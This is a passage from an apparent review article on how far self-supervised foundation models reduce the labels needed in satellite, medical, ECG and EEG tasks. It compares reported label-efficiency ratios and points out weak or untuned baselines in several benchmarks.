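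The second baseline suggests that most of the gain over the convolutional baseline came from the transformer encoder rather than from pretraining on satellite and aerial images. Without that second baseline, the study would have looked like a clear success for pretraining. Kristen and colleagues used all their labels, however, so the result does not show how the models would compare with fewer.

Hester, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with less*, directly tested training with few labels and found a moderate saving in the labels needed. They wanted to map land cover across all of Mississippi at a resolution of one metre. Labelling one patch of 256 by 256 metres well can take more than 30 minutes, so 1,000 patches could take about 500 hours without software assistance.

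They pretrained a convolutional encoder on 377,921 unlabelled patches from the same state with BYOL, a self-distillation method similar to DINO, except that the student predicts the teacher's features instead of its category probabilities. The comparison encoder had only ImageNet weights. The score is macro F1, which balances missed pixels against false alarms in each class and averages over the classes.

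With a linear probe and 250 labelled patches, BYOL scored 52.5% and the ImageNet encoder scored 33.2%. Fine-tuning removed most of this gap. Averaged over six network designs and three training sizes, the ImageNet encoder scored 67.3% and BYOL from random weights scored 65.6%. Continuing from ImageNet weights with BYOL scored highest, at 69.0%. For the best design, a U-Net with 750 patches, this extra pretraining added 1.5 points.

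These averages allow a rough estimate of the labels saved. When the number of labelled patches rose from 250 to 750, the ImageNet networks gained 3.3 points and the networks with both kinds of pretraining gained 2.1. With 250 patches, the networks with both kinds scored about 68%, which the ImageNet networks would have reached with roughly 500 to 600. They therefore needed 0.4 to 0.5 times as many labelled patches, which saves at least 120 hours of labelling at half an hour a patch.

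Hester and colleagues combined four of the best networks to map more than 123 billion pixels, with an overall accuracy of 87.1%. The map is reliable for water and forest, but it missed 43% of barren land.

### Getting hold of the models

A model that needs fewer labels is useful only if people can run it. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) examined the public releases of 89 models between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody outside the original team could download the pretrained weights for 26 of them (29%). Another 19 came with weights but little guidance. Only six had an online service or a graphical interface.

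None of the 63 usable releases documented a way to estimate the uncertainty of individual predictions. This is a serious gap for mapping with few labels, because the user has little data left to check where the map is wrong. Young and colleagues also surveyed 11 scientists at a conservation centre. Of the ten who said what would make them trust a model's output, five chose a clear indication of where it was uncertain, and three chose high accuracy on benchmarks.

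Two projects spare users much of the technical work by publishing ready-made features for places around the world, so that users only have to train a small classifier. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations offers annual features at 10-metre resolution through the company's Earth Engine platform. Tessera, an open model, lets users download its features. But AlphaEarth's features begin in 2017, so Kristen and colleagues could not use them with their 2013 map, and Google has not released the model itself. One scientist in the survey also struggled to find good labels that did not come from satellite data, which AlphaEarth might already have been trained on.

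### Where the saving is real

Pretraining most clearly saves labels on tasks where a network trained from random weights performs poorly with few labels. On the South Sudan crop task in PANGAEA, 11 of the 12 pretrained models beat the U-Net with a tenth of the labels. The U-Net would need almost 60% of the labels to match the best of them, so the ratio of labels the two models need is about 0.17. For building damage, the ratio for the best model is about 0.21. Calving fronts show the same pattern with only 50 labelled scenes.

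With a tenth of the labels, the U-Net beat every pretrained model on floods and debris-covered ice. Its score on each task was less than three points lower than with all the labels, so pretraining had little loss to make up for. But on ice shelves, DOFA beat the U-Net even with all the labels.

Most of these ratios would probably be closer to 1 if the baseline were a fine-tuned ImageNet model. On French crops with a tenth of the labels, TerraMind still led such a model by 4.7 points, but on floods only DINO beat the ImageNet model. The Mississippi ratio of 0.4 to 0.5 already allows for ImageNet weights. It is similar to the 0.36 to 0.50 estimated earlier for DOFA-Large in Xu and colleagues' tests, although the baseline there started from random weights.

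Fifty fully labelled tiles usually provide far more information than 50 field survey points. A tile of 256 by 256 pixels contains 65,536 labelled pixels, while a field visit yields one labelled point. The AlphaEarth tests used labels closer to those from field surveys, and in those tests existing learned features did not always beat hand-designed ones.

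## Medical images

Models for medical images are usually tested on either diagnosis, which assigns one label to the whole image, or outlining, which labels every pixel or, in a 3D scan, every voxel (the 3D equivalent). The best-known claim that self-supervised models need far fewer labels concerns diagnosis from images of the retina.

### RETFound's label savings

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues pretrained RETFound on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images by masked reconstruction. It has one version for colour photographs and another for OCT scans, which use light to show a cross-section of the retina. Patients with diabetes at Moorfields Eye Hospital supplied 90% of the photographs and 85% of the scans.

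The paper compares RETFound with three models that have the same network design and fine-tuning procedure but different pretraining:

- supervised learning on 14 million labelled ImageNet photographs
- self-supervised learning on 1.4 million ImageNet photographs
- self-supervised learning on the retinal images alone

RETFound itself learned from the ImageNet photographs first and the retinal images afterwards.

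Zhou and colleagues measured label efficiency on four tasks. For diabetic retinopathy, RETFound matched the other models on two public datasets, with 45% of the training data on MESSIDOR-2 and 50% on IDRiD. If the other models had all the data, the ratios are 0.45 and 0.50, similar to the 0.4 to 0.5 for land cover in Mississippi. The other two tasks were to predict from a photograph whether a patient would develop heart failure or have a heart attack within three years. RETFound did better than the others on both with only 10% of the labels, but the paper does not make clear whether the others also had 10%. If they had all the labels, the ratio is below 0.1. If they also had 10%, the result does not show how many labels RETFound saved.

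These experiments directly test whether pretrained models need fewer labels, because they vary the number of labels and keep the network the same. But the main text gives the sizes of the training sets only as percentages, so 10% could mean a few hundred patients or several thousand. The labels for heart failure and heart attack came from hospital admission records, which the researchers had linked to the eye images, so no specialist had to grade the images. Such labels are scarce because few patients fall ill, so the largest saving in labels is weak evidence of how much expert annotation time pretraining saves.

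The dataset size is known for one task in the paper, predicting which patients with wet macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within a year. Zhou and colleagues had data on 1,566 patients and used 55% of them, about 860, for training. RETFound scored an AUROC of 0.862 from photographs, compared with 0.830 for the model pretrained on ImageNet labels.

A fuller comparison could shrink the advantage. None of the three rivals was a convolutional network, a common choice for medical images, and all the models used the same training settings, which were not tuned for each rival. The confidence intervals are very narrow, but they come from five training runs scored on the same test patients, so they show how much results vary between runs, not how much they would vary with different patients.

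Age may explain part of the results for heart disease. When the heart attack patients were on average 5.3 years older than the healthy ones, a simple formula using only age reached an AUROC of 0.63, better than both models pretrained on ImageNet. RETFound's score stayed stable when Zhou and colleagues chose healthy patients closer in age, so the model must have used more than age.

RETFound also lost much of its accuracy on outside data. For predicting stroke, its AUROC fell by 0.16 with photographs (from 0.754 to about 0.59) and by 0.19 with OCT scans when the researchers tested it on participants in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, instead of Moorfields patients. The model pretrained on retinal images alone predicted stroke about as well in UK Biobank, although RETFound still led on most of the other diseases.

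### Retesting RETFound with 100 images

*Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model* (Yew, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested RETFound with fixed numbers of labelled photographs, down to 50 from people with a disease and 50 from people without it. It compared RETFound with three supervised networks that started from ImageNet weights: the convolutional ResNet50 and the transformers ViT-base and SwinV2. The study is not fully independent, because two of RETFound's developers co-wrote it.

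For eye diseases, RETFound had little or no advantage over the best baseline. All four models detected cataract and visual impairment about equally well, even with 100 images. For diabetic retinopathy with 250 or 500 images, RETFound beat ResNet50 and ViT-base but not SwinV2. For glaucoma with 400 or fewer images, it beat ResNet50 in nearly every test, but SwinV2 again performed about as well. With ResNet50 as the only baseline, a study would have shown a clear benefit from retinal pretraining. The habitat study in the Austrian Alps would similarly have shown a clear benefit from pretraining if its convolutional U-Net had been the only baseline.

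RETFound did better at detecting disease elsewhere in the body from a photograph of the eye. With 100 images, it scored 0.822 for chronic kidney disease, compared with 0.778 for SwinV2 and 0.743 for ViT-base. For high blood pressure it scored 0.705, compared with 0.634 for ResNet50 and 0.648 for SwinV2. For diabetes the scores were 0.648, 0.612 and 0.580, all too low to be of much use. With the full datasets, RETFound had no clear advantage on any of the three diseases. Theory predicts that the gain will fade in this way as labels are added.

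Yew and colleagues suggest that RETFound learned fine details, such as the pattern of blood vessels, by reconstructing retinal images, and that ImageNet photographs cannot teach these details. This is plausible, but the training settings may also have contributed to RETFound's advantage. The baselines trained at one fixed learning rate for 40 passes through the data, whatever the size of the dataset. With 100 images in batches of 16, this is only about 280 training steps, so the baselines may have been undertrained. However, SwinV2 did well on eye diseases with the same settings, so the settings cannot fully explain the advantage. The researchers also used a labelled validation set to choose the best version of each model, so the total number of labels was probably more than 100.

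Other groups have found smaller differences or none. In *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound*, Du, Nair and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RETFound and an ImageNet ResNet-50 to detect disease features on OCT images. With a separate model for each feature, RETFound's average AUROC was 0.80 and ResNet-50's was 0.78. With one model for all the features, the averages were 0.75 and 0.76, respectively. All 1,770 labelled images were slices from just 110 eyes, so the dataset was smaller than the image count suggests.

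*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) compared RETFound with the combined vote of three convolutional networks. On test images from the same source as the training data, RETFound's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. On three outside datasets, it was 7 to 10 points lower. This was a hard test, because a vote of three networks usually does better than a single network. The researchers also fine-tuned RETFound only once. The comparison is still relevant to clinics, which could train three convolutional networks themselves.

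RETFound may also have needed less data than its developers used. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* presents a rival, RETFound-Green, trained on half as much data. In a comparison run by the rival's own developers, a linear probe on RETFound-Green's frozen features did about as well as a fully fine-tuned RETFound.

### Tumours in CT scans

Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, studied much smaller training sets. They pretrained a convolutional encoder on 11,467 lesions in CT scans from 2,312 patients, using a modified SimCLR that contrasts pieces of scan with and without a lesion. Pretraining used no diagnoses, but it did require people to have already marked where the lesions were, so a hospital with an archive of unmarked scans would have to mark the lesions before repeating it.

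The researchers then adapted the encoder in two ways, by training a linear probe and by fine-tuning. The baselines included a network trained from random weights and two public pretrained models for 3D scans, Med3D and Models Genesis.

One task was to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones. With all 507 training nodules, the fine-tuned encoder had the highest AUROC, 0.944, and Med3D came second with 0.917, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 254, 101 and 51 nodules, a linear probe on the frozen encoder beat every baseline, while the fine-tuned encoder's performance dropped sharply at 101. A clinic with 50 labelled nodules would therefore do better to leave the encoder frozen, as one would expect, since a linear probe has fewer weights to fit.

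The result was similar for identifying which part of the body a lesion was in. The linear probe outperformed all the baselines at every reduced training size, but the fine-tuned encoder no longer had a significant lead with 20% of the labels or fewer. This task was easier for the pretrained encoder because the lesions came from the same collection as its pretraining data. The paper gives the smallest training set as 505 lesions, or 10%, but 10% of the 3,830 lesions for training and tuning would be 383. The true number is uncertain because 505 is a tenth of the training and test lesions combined.

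For the hardest task, Pai and colleagues used scans of 291 lung cancer patients from one centre to predict who would survive for two years. They tested the models on two outside groups:

| Outside group | Patients | AUROC of the linear probe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUNG1 | 420 | 0.638 | 0.584 to 0.692 |
| RADIO | 133 | 0.653 | 0.532 to 0.771 |

The linear probe scored highest in both groups, but it ranked patients only moderately well. In the RADIO group, its only significant lead was over the network trained from random weights, which scored 0.520, close to guessing. All the test patients came from outside the training centre, so these scores do not measure how much accuracy the model lost on outside patients.

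In these experiments, pretraining gave better scores with few labels. They do not give a label-efficiency ratio, which would require finding how many nodules a baseline needs to match the score the linear probe reached with 51.

### When 1% is still hundreds of images

REMEDIS, Google's model from 2022, achieved the largest reduction in labels among these early results. Chia and colleagues report that it needed 93% fewer labels than a fully supervised model to predict macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in images from a different camera and population. The reduction therefore applies to a clinic that adapts a model to its own patients, and the percentage does not show how many images that clinic would have to label.

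Self-supervision was only part of REMEDIS's pretraining. According to *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification*, the model started from weights trained on some 300 million everyday images, then continued training with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images. The everyday images had labels, so although REMEDIS may well save doctors a great deal of time, we cannot tell from its results how much of the saving comes from the unlabelled scans.

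*Self-Supervision for Medical Image Classification* trained simple classifiers on DINO features and matched published supervised results with 1% of the labels for bone marrow cells and 10% for endoscopy and skin images. These small percentages still amounted to between 25 and 250 labelled images per class. If anything, the comparison favoured the supervised results, because they came from validation images, which tend to give higher scores than a separate test set.

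In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, several convolutional networks trained from scratch matched frozen pretrained encoders at about 2,000 to 4,000 labelled cell images. A laboratory that had labelled 10% of a collection of 100,000 images would have more than that.

Some papers call a model label-efficient because its pretraining needed no labels. Megahed, Ducharme and colleagues (2025), in *USF-MAE*, pretrained a masked autoencoder on about 370,000 ultrasound images and tested it on three kinds of tumour. It beat standard networks on all three, and on two it also beat UltraSam, a model pretrained on some 280,000 images with human-drawn outlines. Matching UltraSam without those outlines saves labelling work in pretraining, but the results do not show how many tumours a hospital must label for a new task.

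### Outlining structures in 3D scans

Outlining takes far more expert time per scan than giving a diagnosis, so needing fewer labels would help more here. In 2025 the SSL3D competition compared ways of pretraining for 3D scans under standard conditions, to identify the most effective self-supervised methods (German Cancer Research Center, DKFZ, 2025). The pretraining data covered about 114,000 head and neck scans from 34,191 people.

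Entrants had to use one of two networks, a convolutional one or a vision transformer, each with about 100 million weights. According to Munk and colleagues, this let the organisers fine-tune every entry themselves. No team could therefore win by tuning its model more carefully for the final tasks.

*From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges* (Gordaliza, Banus and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that won one track of SSL3D and one of FOMO25. The entry was a convolutional U-Net pretrained by masked reconstruction. During pretraining, some of its features also had to match an outline of the person's anatomy, which should be the same in every scan of that person, and others had to predict whether the person was healthy. That prediction relied on health labels, so the pretraining was not purely self-supervised.

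Convolutional entries beat transformers by 2.5% in average Dice and 8% in classification accuracy. Gordaliza and colleagues call the tests few-shot, but they don't report the number of labelled cases or the score of a network without pretraining. The results therefore show which kind of pretraining worked best, but we can't tell from them how many labels it saved.

An earlier benchmark on the same scans, *An OpenMind for 3D medical vision self-supervised learning* (2024), does include networks without pretraining. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues pretrained the same two networks with several methods, then fine-tuned them on half of each of 12 outlining and three classification datasets. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the convolutional network. VoCo is a contrastive method for 3D scans.

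| Pretraining | Outlining (Dice) | Classification (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| None, longer training | 70.5 | not tested |
| Masked autoencoder | **70.9** | 63.6 |
| SimCLR | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| VoCo | 68.5 | **68.2** |

With equal training time on the labelled scans, the masked autoencoder's average Dice score was 2.5 points higher than that of the network without pretraining. The lead shrank to 0.4 points when the network without pretraining trained for 1,000 rounds instead of 150, and that network then scored higher on seven of the 12 datasets. The remaining lead came from a single dataset of brain metastases, where the masked autoencoder was 9.0 points ahead. Over the other 11, it was on average 0.3 points behind. Fine-tuning the masked autoencoder for longer raised its average slightly, but in this benchmark pretraining mostly saved computing time.

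A retest of these models also had mixed results. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, fine-tuned 21 pretrained models and two randomly initialised networks on 14 tasks. The randomly initialised convolutional network came second at estimating a person's age from a brain scan, ahead of all seven versions of the same network pretrained on the full collection. It also beat all seven at estimating the time since a stroke, but came near the bottom at outlining kidney tumours and brain arteries.

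No model was among the top three on every task, and seven models each ranked first on at least one of the nine outlining tasks. Choosing a model is therefore also a problem for someone with few labels, because comparing all 23 takes time and labelled validation cases. Tang and colleagues developed a method that uses frozen features to pick three candidates before any fine-tuning. Its shortlist included the best model on four of the nine outlining tasks but on none of the five others.

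Neither benchmark reduced the number of labels. The best evidence on the effect of having fewer labels comes from the learning curves in *nnFoundation*, where the ratio was between 0.56 and 0.78 with 10 to 40 labelled scans. Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026), in *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, compared nine pretraining methods on the same 10,412 CT scans. SMIT, which combines masked reconstruction with self-distillation, lost the least accuracy when labels were few. It also had the highest accuracy overall, so its small loss was not due to poor initial performance, as it was for S12-DINO on ice and snow.

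### Diagnosis and outlining need different features

In the table above, the ranking for outlining is almost the reverse of the ranking for classification. Wald and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction focusing on local detail and contrastive learning on the scan as a whole. They warn that their classification results are less reliable, because the networks without pretraining did poorly and barely exceeded chance at detecting autism.

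Results from other kinds of image agree only in part. In the CT lesion study, contrastive methods were far better than a plain autoencoder at identifying the body part. For RETFound, however, masked reconstruction was better than contrastive learning and self-distillation at detecting most diseases. Zhou and colleagues are cautious about this result because some of the alternatives used a different network. Retinal diseases can also appear as small bleeds or deposits, so diagnosis may depend more on local detail in retinal photographs than in brain scans.

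Freezing the encoder also worked better for classifying 51 lung nodules but much worse for outlining. Wald and colleagues tested several fine-tuning schedules for outlining and found an average Dice of 55 with frozen encoders and 77 with the best schedule, which trained the decoder first and then the whole network. Part of the difference between the two tasks may come from the number of labels, since a single outlined scan labels millions of voxels and a diagnosed nodule supplies only one yes-or-no answer.

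This may also be why pretraining appears to save a smaller share of labels in outlining. The ratios for outlining, 0.56 to 0.78, are higher than RETFound's 0.45 and 0.50 for diabetic retinopathy, even though the outlining ratios come from a comparison with random starting weights, normally the easier baseline to beat. This difference is only suggestive, because there are so few studies and the tasks are so different.

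### Rare diseases

Rare diseases have the fewest labels, so reducing the number needed would matter most for them, but there is little evidence on whether foundation models do this. Yew and colleagues did not test any rare diseases and list them as future work. Diabetes, high blood pressure and cataract are all common, and a clinic that sees them every day can collect 50 cases quickly. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, a screening programme would have to examine about 50,000 people to find 50 cases. Halving the number of cases needed (a ratio of 0.5) would still leave about 25,000 people to examine.

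Parkinson's disease is the closest thing to a rare disease in the RETFound paper. RETFound predicted it with an AUROC of 0.669, the lowest of its four scores for diseases outside the eye. The confidence interval was 0.038 wide, compared with 0.004 for stroke. These intervals measure only the variation between training runs, so the result for Parkinson's disease depended much more on chance in training, probably because there were fewer cases to learn from.

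Good average scores can also hide poor features for a rare class. Pretraining does not reduce the number of labelled cases needed to test a model. With 133 patients in the RADIO group, the confidence interval for survival prediction ran from barely better than guessing to fairly good. A hospital that trained a model on 20 cases of a rare disease and tested it on ten would know even less about how well it worked.

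## Heart and brain recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard hospital ECG lasts about ten seconds and has 12 signals, called leads, that show this activity from different angles. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The skull and scalp weaken and blur the signals, and eye movements and electrical equipment add noise.

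Hospitals record huge numbers of ECGs, but many have no expert diagnosis attached. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MS-ECG-FM* that the report that comes with an ECG is often written by rule-based software that covers only a limited set of findings. Other labels need a second test. Labelling an ECG with the state of the heart valves, for example, requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

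EEG labels are expensive too, and some are unreliable. In a large hospital collection called TUAB, each person has a single label, normal or abnormal, but researchers train models on ten-second pieces of the recordings, so a piece that looks normal may be labelled abnormal. In research on brain-computer interfaces, which let people control devices with brain signals, the label is often the instruction a person received, such as to imagine moving the left hand, and nobody can check whether the person followed it.

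### Eight ECG models against a strong baseline

*Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pretrained models with two supervised networks that started from random weights, using 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. The tasks ranged from standard ECG diagnoses to predicting age, blood test results and death. The stronger supervised network, S4, is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the signal forward in time. It has 2.2 million parameters, compared with 97 million in the largest pretrained model.

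Only five of the eight models learned purely by self-supervision. ECGFounder trained on 10.7 million ECGs with diagnostic labels, so its results are not evidence for learning from unlabelled data. The other two, MERL and ECGFM-KED, learned by matching ECGs with text reports.

The two strongest self-supervised models were ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC. ECG-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a recording. ECG-CPC, which Al-Masud and colleagues developed themselves, learns to pick out what comes next in a recording, using the contrastive method of van den Oord and colleagues. It has only 3.8 million parameters and uses the same kind of layers as S4.

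The table shows AUROC scores after fine-tuning with all the labels.

| Task | S4, supervised | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC | ECGFounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult diagnoses (PTB-XL dataset) | 0.941 | 0.940 | **0.949** | 0.934 |
| Children's diagnoses | 0.897 | **0.911** | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Heart structure and function | 0.819 | 0.817 | **0.831** | 0.817 |
| Heart disease at discharge | 0.780 | 0.772 | **0.781** | 0.768 |
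| Other disease at discharge | 0.714 | 0.711 | **0.719** | 0.701 |
| Clinical deterioration | 0.756 | 0.747 | **0.764** | 0.717 |
| Death | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.803 | **0.810** |
| Intensive care admission | 0.745 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.748 |

Across the adult diagnosis tasks, ECG-JEPA, ECG-CPC and ECGFounder often beat S4 by a statistically significant margin. Four of the other five models generally did not, including HuBERT-ECG, which was pretrained on 9.1 million recordings. On deterioration, death and intensive care admission, no pretrained model was significantly better than S4, and on heart disease at discharge ECG-CPC only matched it. When the pretrained encoders were frozen, S4 compared even better, scoring highest on ten of the 12 tasks that did not involve diagnosis from the ECG itself.

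The other supervised network, Net1D, has the same design as ECGFounder and scored 0.929 on the PTB-XL diagnoses. If Net1D were the only baseline, ECGFounder's pretraining would look like a small success, but S4 scored higher than both.

The pretrained models also needed careful fine-tuning. Al-Masud and colleagues used much lower learning rates for the encoder than for the new classifier. With a single rate for the whole network, ECG-JEPA's score on PTB-XL fell from 0.940 to 0.779, and HuBERT-ECG's fell to 0.499, no better than guessing.

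### How many ECG labels pretraining saves

Al-Masud and colleagues measured the label savings on one dataset, EchoNext, where the model has to predict from the ECG what an echocardiogram would show. They trained S4 and the three leading pretrained models on smaller and smaller subsets, down to 1/128 of the training data. The plotted score is 1 minus the AUROC, averaged over the findings, so lower is better. They then fitted a curve to each model's scores:

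1 − AUROC = C·N^(−α) + L₀

N is the number of labelled recordings, C and α set the height and steepness of the curve, and L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited labels. With 250 labels, S4's curve is at 0.306. ECG-JEPA's curve reaches the same value with about 27 labels, so the label-efficiency ratio is 27/250, or about 0.11.

In the table below, the first four rows are the published ratios, and the last row follows from the published curve parameters.

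| Labels for S4 | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC | ECGFounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | about 0.8 | about 0.5 | about 0.8 |

For 250 to 1,000 labels, the paper's text gives ranges of 0.11 to 0.42 for ECG-JEPA, 0.21 to 0.40 for ECG-CPC and 0.30 to 0.62 for ECGFounder. Judging by the paper's table, the upper ends are for 2,000 labels, and the 0.42 should be 0.40.

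The abstract's claim that pretraining improves label efficiency by a factor of 3.3 to 9 comes from the row for 250 labels, which is probably an extrapolation. EchoNext has about 82,500 usable recordings, and 1/128 of them is about 645, so the smallest training set probably contained several hundred, far more than the 27 that ECG-JEPA supposedly needs. In the row for 2,000 labels, the pretrained models need 800 to 1,240, which is within the tested range, so the ratios of 0.40 for the two self-supervised models are more reliable. They are close to the ratios for land cover in Mississippi and for RETFound on diabetic retinopathy.

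The ratios rise towards 1 as labels are added, which the theory of a fading gain predicts. ECG-JEPA starts with the largest saving but loses it fastest, and with all the labels it scores slightly below S4. ECG-CPC keeps its advantage for longer. A hospital with a few hundred labelled recordings might therefore choose a different model from one with 50,000. The test covers only one dataset, so the savings could be quite different for other heart conditions.

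### Overnight recordings and 1% of the labels

In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained ECG models on ten tasks from eight datasets. They did not vary the number of labels, but some of the datasets contain few patients. They also introduced xECG, a model trained with a variant of DINO. The two views used in training can come from different recordings of the same person, so the encoder learns what stays constant in that person's heart signal.

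After fine-tuning, the pretrained models performed almost equally well on standard short recordings. Their AUROCs on PTB-XL ranged from 0.867 to 0.917 with linear probes and from 0.923 to 0.931 with fine-tuning.

The differences were much larger for detecting sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops, from overnight recordings of 70 people. The best of the earlier pretrained models, ST-MEM, scored 0.702. A supervised network trained from random weights scored 0.853, and xECG, a pretrained network of the same type, scored 0.932. Pretraining helped, but the type of network made a bigger difference. That type could process long stretches of the night, while the earlier models accepted only ten seconds at a time.

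In October 2026, Lewis and colleagues published results for linear probes trained on 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels, with the encoders frozen. Their model, MS-ECG-FM, learned by matching ECGs with several kinds of clinical notes, including echocardiogram reports. The table gives AUROCs on a version of EchoNext.

| Model | Pretrained with | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | nothing | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.761 |
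| MERL | ECG reports | 0.655 | 0.742 | 0.783 |
| MELP | ECG reports | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| ECGFounder | diagnostic labels | 0.683 | 0.772 | 0.792 |
| MS-ECG-FM | several kinds of notes | **0.749** | **0.817** | **0.834** |

MS-ECG-FM scored almost as well with 1% of the labels as the untrained encoder did with all of them. The comparison doesn't show how many labels pretraining would save in practice, because a frozen encoder with random weights is a very weak baseline and no tuned supervised network was included. The notes also contained doctors' findings about heart structure, which EchoNext tests, so the gain did not come from unlabelled recordings alone.

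The other rows show how much the pretraining task matters. With 1% of the labels, MERL did worse than the untrained encoder and MELP only slightly better. Lewis and colleagues explain that ECG reports rarely cover structural heart disease, so a model can learn to match them without retaining signs of it.

### EEG gains that grow with more labels

In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 evaluations for EEG-Arena, a benchmark covering 30 pretrained models, 25 supervised baselines and 57 tasks, including sleep staging, seizure detection and imagined movement. They excluded results from the rankings when a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset.

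Pretrained models beat the supervised baselines on most tasks. Their advantage was less clear on bipolar recordings, which measure the difference between pairs of neighbouring electrodes, than on other recordings. REVE-base, one of the strongest models, had good average ranks on both kinds, so the advantage does not come only from picking a different best model for each task.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten of the models and also trained the same networks from random weights. They repeated this with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels. Pretraining raised the score by an average of only 0.4 percentage points with 2% of the labels, but by 8.2 points with all of them. All ten models benefited from pretraining once they had at least 25% of the labels.

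The argument that pretraining saves labels predicts the opposite. If a pretrained network scores hardly better than one trained from scratch on the same few labels, pretraining has saved few labels or none. Chen and colleagues still argue that pretraining helps when labels are limited, because most of the pretrained models were already ahead after one pass through the training data. But a model that learns faster from a given set of labels does not necessarily need fewer of them.

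### Possible explanations

Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces useful general features, but that fine-tuning needs enough labels to adapt them to a task. Some of their other results fit this explanation. They pretrained versions of REVE-base on 600 to 30,000 hours of data. With more pretraining data, fine-tuning changed the weights less but the final features more, and the scores were higher. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a network that is easy to adapt, although its features may not suit a task at first.

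Evidence from linear probes, which train only the final classifier, is mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *EEG-FM-Compass* that linear probes performed worse than full fine-tuning for most EEG models, often by a wide margin. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026), however, linear probes came within about a point of full fine-tuning for two models, so those models' features needed little adaptation.

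Another possibility is that the gain grows because the baseline is poor. Large networks can be hard to train from random weights, even with all the labels. If such a network stays close to guessing, the pretrained version's lead will grow as labels are added. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested six EEG networks on five datasets without pretraining them. Their average balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, ranged from 0.475 to 0.730, below the 0.735 of EEGNet, a small convolutional network. BrainOmni scored exactly 0.500 on three of the datasets, which is what guessing would give on a two-class task.

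The Alzheimer's study shows how much this can inflate the apparent gain. Pretraining raised REVE's accuracy by 8.5 points, from 57.3% to 65.8%. But EEGNet reached 63.5% without pretraining, so choosing pretrained REVE over EEGNet would gain only 2.3 points. The other model, NeuroRVQ, showed the opposite pattern, with its pretrained version scoring 4.7 points above its own random start and 6.3 above EEGNet.

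The small gain at 2% could also be a floor effect, since neither version of a network can be far ahead if both score close to chance. Many EEG tasks are hard enough for this to happen, but checking would require the absolute scores at each number of labels as well as the differences.

The evidence most directly supports the need for adaptation. Weak baselines probably account for part of the 8.2 points. To find out how many labels pretraining saves in practice, researchers would need to compare the pretrained models with the best small supervised network at every number of labels.

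### Tuning the small networks

Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, tested how much the comparison depends on tuning by evaluating four pretrained models and five supervised networks, first with default settings and then with tuned ones. For the small supervised networks, they used an automated search that tried many designs and training settings and stopped weak candidates early. The pretrained models have a fixed design and take a lot of compute to train, so the researchers tried a short list of settings. EEGNet, a supervised network, had fewer than 10,000 parameters, while the pretrained models had 5.8 million to 253 million.

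The table gives the highest balanced accuracy in each group.

| Dataset and task | Supervised, default | Pretrained, default | Supervised, tuned | Pretrained, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUEV, six types of event | 0.426 | **0.537** | 0.486 | **0.562** |
| TUAB, normal or abnormal | 0.800 | **0.803** | 0.797 | **0.808** |
| BCI IV 2b, imagined hand movement | **0.658** | 0.645 | **0.680** | 0.610 |
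| SEED-IV, four emotions | **0.363** | 0.308 | 0.369 | **0.389** |

Tuning helped the typical supervised network more than the typical pretrained model on three of the four datasets. On TUAB, the average supervised score rose from 0.749 to 0.787, while the average pretrained score stayed at 0.791. A study that used an untuned EEGNet as its only baseline on TUAB would have found that the best pretrained model led by 0.084, compared with 0.027 when both sides are tuned.

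Tuning did not always narrow the gap between the best models. It did on TUEV, but on SEED-IV it moved the pretrained models from second place to first. A few scores fell after tuning, because the settings that work best on validation data do not always work best on test data.

BCI IV 2b is the smallest dataset, with nine people and 240 to 280 trials from each. On this dataset, the tuned EEGNet was significantly better than the leading pretrained models, though all four pretrained models did better than the same networks without pretraining. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining is indispensable when data is scarce, but this is true only if one has already chosen a large network.

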